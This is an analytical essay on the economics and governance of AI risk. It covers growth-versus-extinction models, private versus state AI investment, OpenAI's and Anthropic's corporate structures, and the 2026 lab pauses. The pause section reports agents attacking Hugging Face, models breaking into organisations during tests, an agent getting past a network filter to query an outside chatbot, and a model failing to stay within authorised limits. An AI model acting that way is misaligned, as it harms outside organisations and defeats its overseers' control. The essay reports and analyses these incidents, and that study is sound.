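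The earlier example shows how either effect could outweigh the other. With *m* close to 1 and *Πₐ* = 2, a small agent diverted 4 units. Suppose the controller serves a quarter of all firms and workers receive 40 percent of output. The wage effect then reduces the value the controller puts on useful work by 10 percent, and it diverts about 4.6 units. If its concern for the shared risk added back 15 percent, it would divert about 3.8. The 15 percent is invented, and the real figure would depend on how strongly diversion raises the risk of a common loss.

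This is the closest Pinter comes to an economy run by a computer. If the controller served every firm, it would take full account of the shared risk to profits, but its objective would still include its proxy scores and count lower wages as a saving. Central control by machine would remove the externality only if the machine had the social planner's objective, which Pinter's controller does not.

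The common loss in Pinter's model destroys income, not lives, and an economy can recover from a lost year of output. But most of the harms researchers fear from losing control of AI are permanent.

### Growth against extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a social planner would accept in return for faster growth. They compare two futures. In one, AI never takes over important decisions, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year, and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, people permanently hand over those decisions to transformative AI. Growth might then reach 30 percent a year, because human decisions no longer slow production, but if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies.

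The planner values consumption *C* with the formula

*u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)*

in which *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *θ* is 1 or less (at exactly 1 the formula becomes a logarithm), utility can rise for ever. If *θ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and no amount of wealth can take people past it. The planner also discounts the future at a fixed rate, so that a benefit next year counts for slightly less than the same benefit today.

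The table gives results for growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent. The middle column is for a single gamble at the moment of takeover. The last column is for certain extinction and shows how late it would have to come for the planner to accept it.

| *θ* | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance short of certainty | 20 years |
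| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

For *θ* = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's text gives the acceptable risk as about 0.0028 percent, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent. Their formula confirms the larger figure.

Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the units of consumption. The formula reproduces Growiec and Prettner's results if people today consume 47,000 units, which they interpret as multiples of bare subsistence. When *θ* is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, and at 47,000 units it is already 1.99, so growth can add almost nothing and almost no risk is worth taking. If people today consumed 100 times subsistence, which is closer to life in a rich country, utility would be 1.8. The same formula would then give an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, which is still far from reckless but more than 20 times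 the corrected figure.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests too little in AI safety, and that a planner might refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They prefer values of *θ* above 1, which match most estimates of how individuals treat risk. They warn that nobody knows whether an individual's attitude to uncertain income is a good guide to humanity's attitude to extinction. A person who dies may leave children, but nothing makes up for the loss of everyone.

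Growiec and Prettner build on Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, which treats AI as a one-off gamble. Jones found the same dividing line at *θ* = 1, above which "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". Growiec and Prettner add the danger of an AI that begins with good aims but later resists correction. When the planner would accept a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction, it would accept a chance of about 1.2 percent that such an AI ends humanity after 50 years, because it discounts the later loss.

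These models contain no market, so they do not show that a planner would be more careful than one. In them, a benevolent planner's limit on risk could lie anywhere from almost none to almost certain extinction, depending on one number that describes human preferences. Pinter groups Jones's paper with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, as work on the risks that people take when they develop or adopt a technology. In Pinter's own model, the machine makes the risky choice. A planner who slowed adoption to a sensible speed would still face agents that divert capacity at any speed.

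Growiec and Prettner leave markets out of their calculations, but they argue that firms will hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs, and that firms that would rather keep some decisions for people won't be able to afford to once their competitors stop doing so. Growiec and Prettner think this pressure is perhaps strongest in military uses, where no market is involved.

### From a social planner to a real government

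A social planner counts everyone's losses, but a government answers to its own country and takes its rivals into account. In the invented example at the start, the government that would bear a quarter of the damage decided to wait, because an expected loss of $12.5 billion outweighed a gain of $10 billion. If it also valued staying ahead of a hostile neighbour at $5 billion, it would release the agent.

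Supporters of a national race sometimes argue this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says they see the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects this view, arguing that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that supporters of racing exaggerate its benefits, so a state can have selfish reasons to hold back. If that is right, a government could act more like the planner just by seeing its own interests clearly. Governments also have plenty of potential rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and says that several of the organisations running them dismissed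 concerns about safety.

The same paper warns that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Governments can classify research, so they may be better at keeping secrets than companies. In the race model, greater secrecy might slow the race a little, but it would also make any agreement between countries harder to check. A country that learns it is behind may be the most dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied volunteers in a simplified race and concluded that falling behind leads to unsafe development.

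Real governments also tend to have shorter horizons than a planner. With *θ* = 1.5, raising the discount rate in Growiec and Prettner's calculation from 3 to 5 percent brings the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction forward from 196 years to 118. But a more patient planner is not always more cautious. With *θ* = 1, a planner with a discount rate of only 0.2 percent a year would accept an 88 percent chance of immediate extinction, against 45 percent at the usual rate, because a patient planner values the long period of wealth after success more. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. A government run by such a person might act as if *θ* were 1 or less.

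The remaining problem is that real planners have poor information, while the planners in the models know every parameter. Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction run from near zero to near certainty, so a government that set its limit at 0.28 percent could not tell whether the risk was above that. Growiec and Prettner also point out that a planner needs to know what to maximise. Maximising total welfare favours an enormous population with lives barely worth living, while maximising average welfare could favour a very small one.

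Pinter tested a small charge on AI capacity, with the proceeds returned to households. Charging the sector with heavy diversion raised welfare and charging the other sector lowered it, so a government that mixed up the two would do harm. But the same charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 combinations he tried. A government that knew little about which agents were misbehaving could therefore still improve on the market by making computing capacity slightly more expensive for everyone, provided it was willing to build AI more slowly than a rival that imposed no charge.

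## Whether profit brings transformative AI sooner than state direction would

A government that charges companies for computing capacity accepts slower progress in exchange for less risk. How much progress it gives up depends on how much of the current pace comes from private profit. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If profit brought it ten years sooner than state direction would, capitalism would leave ten fewer years for safety work, even if it had no effect on how AI systems acquire their goals.

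### Barnett's argument about who owns the computers

Matthew Barnett argued in a comment replying to Lovely that capitalism speeds up AI because people can expect an income from owning computers. He has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He thinks AI progress depends mainly on amassing computing power, both to train models and to run them for customers, and that private owners who expect huge returns have good reason to amass it. A central planner could decide to spend 20 percent of national output on computers, but Barnett thinks the responsible officials' motive could be weak because they might gain no more from it than any other citizen.

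Private owners can have a much stronger financial motive to invest in AI than state officials do. Suppose $100 billion of chips will bring in $200 billion, a profit of $100 billion. A founder who owns a tenth of the company that buys them gains $10 billion. A minister who places the same order for a country of 100 million people gains $1,000 if everyone shares the profit equally. Barnett mostly sees this as an advantage of capitalism, but he accepts that someone who fears rapid AI could use the same reasoning to argue for restraining markets.

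Rapley (2025) writes that provincial governments in China compete to meet national growth targets and steer resources to local firms. An official whose promotion depends on such a target may push hard for investment without owning any of it. But railways and housing count towards a growth target as well as data centres, so the target gives officials no special reason to favour AI.

### What companies and governments spend

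Private owners outspend governments on AI by a wide margin, as Barnett would expect. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet put $496.7 billion into data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. They spent $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the companies' forecasts for all of 2026 and gets $720 to $740 billion. Not all of that is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

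Public spending on AI is harder to measure than private spending, because military budgets are partly secret and Chinese local governments invest through many separate funds. The known sums are small by comparison. In the mid-2020s the US government spent around $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research. In 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about $8 billion, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, $78.7 billion, was more than twice those three sums combined.

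But profit can also slow investment. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 percent in a day in October 2026, although investors were also worried about slow growth in its search business. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS) describes a Bank of America survey from the following month, in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies in general to invest more.

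Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. This looks a little like the start of Pueyo's scenario, in which firms that keep their earnings outgrow firms that pay their owners, except that Alphabet's shareholders could sell their shares, and many did. Private firms accumulate capital quickly as long as investors expect a return, but a state that feared a rival might continue even after investors stopped expecting one.

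### Computing power in public and private hands

Computing power is a more direct measure than spending. Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. At these rates, the ratio between them grows almost sixfold in five years.

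The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of all such systems, so one missing machine could change the figures noticeably. Pilz and colleagues still think the shift in ownership is real. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the data may understate the shift.

A government owned the most powerful known AI supercomputer in June of every year from 2019 to 2023, before companies took the lead. Two of the machines, Summit and Frontier, were at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, and the third was the Chinese system Sunway OceanLight. Summit was still the leading machine in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that convinced many investors of AI's potential. Oak Ridge had the hardware to train such a model, but its job was to serve many branches of science, and nobody there stood to gain from risking most of its computing power on a single chatbot.

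This supports Barnett, with the qualification that most companies did not bet on large language models either. Private ownership let a few people who believed in the technology raise money and act without having to persuade a ministry. A ministry could have made the same bet, but only if such people had happened to be in charge. Once the companies' products sold, others copied them. Pilz and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which investment pays for better AI, which attracts users and more investment.

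### What states have done when they gave priority

States can also move quickly when their leaders decide that something matters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about three years from its start in 1942. Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each project's peak cost as a share of US output. The table compares these with two state AI programmes of the 1980s and the big companies' forecasts for 2026. The 1980s figures are rough ten-year averages.

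| Programme | Who paid | Share of national output in a year | Equivalent in today's US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | US government | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, at its peak | US government | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | US government | about 0.002% | $0.6 billion |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | Japanese government | under 0.002% | $0.5 billion |
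| Four technology companies, 2026 | Investors and customers | a little over 2% | $720–740 billion |

Berg and Ho then estimate how large a training run an Apollo-sized AI project could carry out. They assume that the US government spends $244 billion a year for three years, that four fifths of it goes on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. A 100-day training run, with chips working at 40 percent of capacity, would then use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second method pools all the AI chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, would probably sell in the United States, and gives about 3 × 10²⁹. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The project would draw 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, which they think a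 government with emergency powers could arrange.

These estimates depend on political support and on a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could cut off. Berg and Ho also warn that engineers need time for trial runs before such a jump, however much money they have. They counted from 2025, so a project that started now would finish later than they estimated.

Their calculation bears on Barnett's argument, though they do not discuss how. The $244 billion a year was about what they expected companies to spend on AI hardware anyway, and in 2026 the four companies plan to spend three times as much, though not all on AI. The state's advantage is therefore that a single project can use all the chips at once, whereas competing companies divide them among rival models. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips, with no extra money, would bring the largest training runs forward by about a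 year.

A state that relies on a single project risks backing the wrong technology, as Japan did in the 1980s. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned the Fifth Generation project as a ten-year effort to build computers that reasoned from stored facts. Researchers built the machines, using special hardware and a programming language based on logic. But ordinary chips improved so quickly that cheaper general-purpose computers caught up, and few customers wanted the software. The plan also left out neural networks, the approach behind today's AI.

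The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Each needed several unsolved technologies, such as machine vision and speech recognition, to mature on schedule and then work together, and this did not happen. New managers who doubted the AI work moved money towards faster general-purpose computers.

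Neither case is much evidence of what a determined state could do today. Spending on Strategic Computing, as a share of national output, was about 1/200 of spending on the Manhattan Project. The technology was also too immature for anyone to succeed. Private companies that sold reasoning programs and special computers to run them collapsed in the same decade, and no 1980s budget could have bought the computing power that neural networks turned out to need.

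The successes and failures differ in how much people knew at the start. Scientists had discovered fission in 1938, and by 1942 they had a fairly clear idea of what to build, so the remaining work was largely engineering on an enormous scale. The planners of the Fifth Generation did not know what would work. When nobody knows the right approach, many independent investors have a better chance of finding it than a state does, because at least one of them will probably fund it. Once the approach is public knowledge, a state can spend heavily on it. If transformative AI now mainly needs larger versions of existing systems, a government could plausibly build it as fast as companies or faster, but if it needs several more discoveries, companies probably keep their advantage.

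### The public base of private AI

Comparing profit with state direction also makes profit look more effective than it is, because AI companies build on public work. University researchers, many of them with government grants, kept working on neural networks through decades when companies had little use for them. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that universities produced about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in 2012 and only 10 percent in 2023. Companies took the lead after neural networks had begun to work.

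Governments also protect the industry. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, which limits the hardware available to American companies' strongest foreign competitors. In 2025 it began programmes to support very large data centres. No AI industry has ever developed without public research or state protection, so the historical record can only show that profit speeds up the later stages of development, when a product is close.

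### Whether sooner means riskier

Barnett and his business partners think people can change little about transformative AI except when it arrives. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that societies discover technologies in an order fixed by physics and economics, and that bans only delay the inevitable. For example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium in 1886. They also oppose delay because full automation could bring cures and wealth, and people would suffer in each year without them. Their company, Mechanize, would profit if others agreed, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

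The essay's examples are weaker evidence about timing than about order. Hall and Héroult both worked in market economies, so the coincidence cannot show how quickly another kind of economy would have made the same discovery. The comparison of Spain and the Aztecs suggests that dates can differ greatly. Both societies had developed irrigation and currency, but in 1519 only Spain had steel and guns. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, rejects its determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

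People worried about misalignment can accept much of what Barnett and colleagues say, because even if barriers only delay AI, the delay may give safety researchers the time they need. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress. Even an extra year or two could help a great deal if researchers were close to a reliable way of detecting hidden goals, but very little if they had no idea how to look for them.

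A slower economy reduces the risk only if safety work slows less than AI does. In an invented example, dangerous AI is six years away and reliable methods of control are ten, which leaves four unsafe years. If the whole field moved at half speed, the dates would become twelve and twenty years, and the unsafe period would double. But some safety work, such as theory, inspection methods and law, does not depend on having the newest models. If half of safety progress were of this kind, control would take a little over thirteen years, and the unsafe period would shrink to sixteen months.

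Commercial AI companies employ many safety researchers, who learn from studying the companies' latest models. A weaker profit motive would therefore hinder safety work somewhat, but it would probably hinder the development of larger models much more, because nearly all the money goes to that development.

The usual objection to delay is that unused computing hardware would accumulate in the meantime, which researchers call a hardware overhang. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. If governments banned large training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips at the same rate, the first run after the ban could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Developers would skip the models in between, whose smaller failures might have warned them.

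The size of the jump depends on why the delay happens. By Barnett's own reasoning, companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them, so in an economy that offered less profit from AI, they would buy fewer and little computing power would accumulate. Chips would still improve, perhaps because of demand from games and science. At the 30 percent a year that Berg and Ho assume, a given budget would buy about 1.7 times as much computing power after two years, which is modest compared with a 16-fold jump.

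So the overhang argument counts against a temporary ban on training during an AI boom, but much less against an economy that invested more slowly all along. It also counts against changing the system late. A government that let companies build tens of millions of chips and then nationalised them could make the kind of leap that Berg and Ho describe, to a model about 500 times larger than the largest they knew of. For safety, the worst order of events could be for companies to accumulate chips and the state to then concentrate them.

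### If rival states carried on

All this assumes that nobody else builds the same system in the meantime. If American companies stopped at some danger point and a rival reached it nine months later, the world would gain nine months, even if the Americans waited ten years. A slowdown by the leader alone delays the danger by at most the next developer's lag, plus any time that developer loses by having nobody to follow.

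That distance is probably short. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, and estimates of how far these trail the best closed models run from a few months to about a year. But in March 2025 the American AI supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data had almost nine times the computing power of the Chinese ones. Such a short lead despite so much more computing power suggests that followers get a lot of help from the leader, by reading its published research or training on its models' answers. If so, they would also slow down somewhat when the leader did.

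A state that wanted AI for military reasons could make up some of this loss by spending more and by concentrating resources in a way that competing companies can't, but it would still need chips. Pilz and colleagues report that China has had to rely on inferior American chips or its own, because it has struggled to make or import the equipment for better ones. If American companies slowed down, the United States could therefore use export controls to lengthen its lead and gain more time than a slowdown alone would give. But China's government might see the combination as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and spend whatever it took to catch up.

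## Whether nonprofit founding kept AI labs out of the race

Any slowdown needs at least one leading developer that is willing to slow down. OpenAI's founders tried to create such a developer in 2015 by setting up a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. By November 2026 OpenAI had shareholders, who valued it at $1.25 trillion. Its leaders published a reason for nearly every step of that change.

### From donations to investors

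Elon Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In the founding post, OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on helping people. Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that the backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

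The founders also saw Google as a rival. In a May 2015 email, which their later lawsuit made public, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. The wish to develop AI first is therefore older than OpenAI's investors, products and revenue.

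In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The aim was to avoid a late-stage race that left no time for precautions.

The promise was weak in practice because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close to building AGI, careful enough and had the right values. Nobody outside could enforce it, and a laboratory that distrusts its competitors will rarely find one that qualifies. The Charter also committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that policy and safety work alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI had no investors when it published the Charter, so its wish to lead did not come from pressure to earn them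 a return.

OpenAI has never invoked the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles left it out, although the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June.

Staying at the front of AI research cost more than donors were giving. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, explaining that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. It said that no existing legal form let it raise that much money and still serve its mission, so it created a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests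 conflicted with the mission.

When OpenAI announced that it was opening to investors, it also listed "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives" among the dangers of AGI. OpenAI's leaders shared some of the worries of capitalism's critics but still took investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months after the announcement (Kahn 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

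In a later post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI justified the cap on safety grounds, saying that without one, shareholders might gain from chasing unlimited value and deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap changes incentives only near the cap. An investor who put $10 million into the first round could take out up to $1 billion, and until the stake was worth that much, they gained from every extra dollar of growth as an ordinary shareholder would.

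### The board's attempt to use its power

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The structure was supposed to work this way. The directors who voted to remove him owed their duty to the mission, and they neither needed nor sought Microsoft's consent.

The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. It put in doubt an upcoming sale of OpenAI employees' shares that valued the company at around $86 billion. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

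It is hard to say how much of this was due to equity. Many employees liked Altman, and the board gave them almost no explanation, so the staff of an ordinary charity might have revolted too. But charity employees would not have had large sums at stake in that week's share sale, and a charity would not usually have a business partner able to hire the entire staff. The capped-profit arm had given employees a strong reason to resist the board that depended on them.

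The episode is an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit board can stop a dangerous project. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board failed to replace one executive, which is easier than stopping a project.

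### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure again. Fortune (2024) quoted its explanation that investors, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors in its latest rounds could reportedly take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI missed deadlines for restructuring. OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

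OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake that Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt releases.

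OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. If a first-round stake of $10 million grew to $3 billion, the old rules would have sent $2 billion of that to the nonprofit, but the investor now keeps it all. OpenAI presents the Foundation's ordinary shares as a way to align long-term incentives around impact and growth. The shares also mean that the Foundation loses money if a safety decision lowers OpenAI's value. A 10% drop would have cost it about $13 billion at the 2025 price.

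Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the latest mission statement no longer contains the word "safely". This is slight evidence of the company's conduct, since a company can drop a word and keep the practice, or do the reverse.

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charity. He sought Altman's removal, a reversal of the restructuring, and damages that press reports put at between $79 billion and $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually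 Ruled On The Merits*. Musk announced an appeal, and an antitrust claim remained open.

According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers also presented evidence that Musk himself had agreed in 2018 OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors to build the models it was working on. The two sides disagreed bitterly about who should control the company, but both apparently accepted that donations would probably not be enough to pay for it.

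### What OpenAI costs now

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it sought another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. In November it raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the $1 billion that backers promised in 2015 would cover about eight days of losses, and the Gates Foundation's endowment of about $86 billion would cover roughly two years. A very rich donor could have paid for OpenAI's work in 2019, but no charity could fund the company's present spending for long.

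OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Altman said in September that it would not list that year, because even a 10 percent risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that some things were "likely easier as a private company". The safety reason may be sincere, but OpenAI was also losing money and had trouble getting the price it wanted, which are ordinary reasons to wait. Interfax-Ukraine reports that a listing is expected in 2027.

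### Anthropic's trust and its dropped pledge

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its structure looks like an attempt to avoid OpenAI's troubles. It was a public benefit corporation with investors from the start, so it never had to convert a charity. Its stated public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, so people harmed by an AI system cannot.

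The stronger safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust freely chooses only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to that director's appointment or removal. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four directors as the trust's.

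If the trustees wanted to stop a release that the founders supported, they would have to act through the board, because they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote against the release, but the three directors elected by shareholders would probably side with the founders. The seventh director, whom the trustees could not replace alone, would then decide the outcome. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Anthropic has thus made a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 less likely, partly by giving its outside overseers less power to cause one.

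The trust did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its best-known safety promise. In 2023 the company pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, even though the model has no shareholders. But fear of losing customers could also explain Anthropic's change, so the change doesn't establish whether rivalry or commercial pressure mattered more.

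In September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. As Zvi reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but will slow development only if others do. He also notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. Amodei sounded firmer when the shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business or political pressure.

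Whether Anthropic could afford to keep that promise depends on its bills. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing raised $81.3 billion, most of it for the company. It could therefore pay a year's bills even if it earned nothing, and it would still earn money from existing models during a pause in training. A pause of several years would be much harder, because the contracts are based on demand for computing continuing to grow.

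### DeepMind and LawZero

DeepMind had the opposite problem to OpenAI's. Google paid for its computers and covered its losses, but DeepMind's founders did not control the company. They spent years negotiating for more independence. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had proposed a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to speed up its AI work. DeepMind's founders could no longer decide whether to join the race, though an independent DeepMind might have joined it too.

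LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, chose to stay out of the race. It began with about $30 million from donors. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system could check whether an action proposed by another company's agent is dangerous.

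Anthropic raised about 2,700 times as much in its listing as LawZero did at its launch. LawZero needs no customers and has no reason to rush out a product, so in that sense its nonprofit form works. But it cannot control how fast the leading companies move, and its safety system will protect people only if those companies use it. A nonprofit laboratory that stays out of the race avoids adding to the danger, but it can slow the race only by persuading others.

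### The pauses of 2026

If profit always outweighed caution, companies would never stop on their own. In 2026 both leading American laboratories did.

| Developer | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks for the release training; the largest run waited until 28 August |
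| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident of extra safeguards; it set no date |
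| OpenAI, September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Shelved |

The companies themselves announced the pauses in training, while the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the shelved release. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents over the summer in which its agents had probed US government websites, but OpenAI reported that the escape on 20 September triggered it.

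These decisions cost money, and they are evidence that a profit-seeking developer can stop, but they are much weaker evidence that one would stop for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its August pause, and both companies went on selling models throughout. By late October Zvi was waiting for version 6.2. The pauses also followed incidents that had already happened, some of which harmed outsiders who could sue, and a company has commercial reasons to fix faults like that. The pauses don't show what a company would do about a danger that only its own researchers could see, or one whose harm would fall almost entirely on others.

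Competition may also have made these pauses easier than usual. Anthropic and OpenAI ran into trouble within weeks of each other, so neither gave the other a long head start. Meta, a conventional company without a foundation or a trust, delayed its Muse model that summer, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns. A company evidently doesn't need an unusual legal form to delay a model briefly.

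### Ownership, money and rivals

OpenAI is one laboratory, and nobody can observe how it would have developed had it started in 2015 as an investor-owned company. Its founders chose both its nonprofit form and its ambitions, so the form cannot explain the ambitions. The record still allows a rough separation of three influences.

The need for capital best explains the changes in ownership. OpenAI opened itself to investors in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when it had hardly any customers to lose, and it cited the cost of computing as its main reason. It gave much the same reason in 2024. These changes show that this nonprofit could not pay for what it had decided to do. They do not prove that nonprofits are unstable in general, since a charity with several billion dollars of its own might have kept its original form in 2019.

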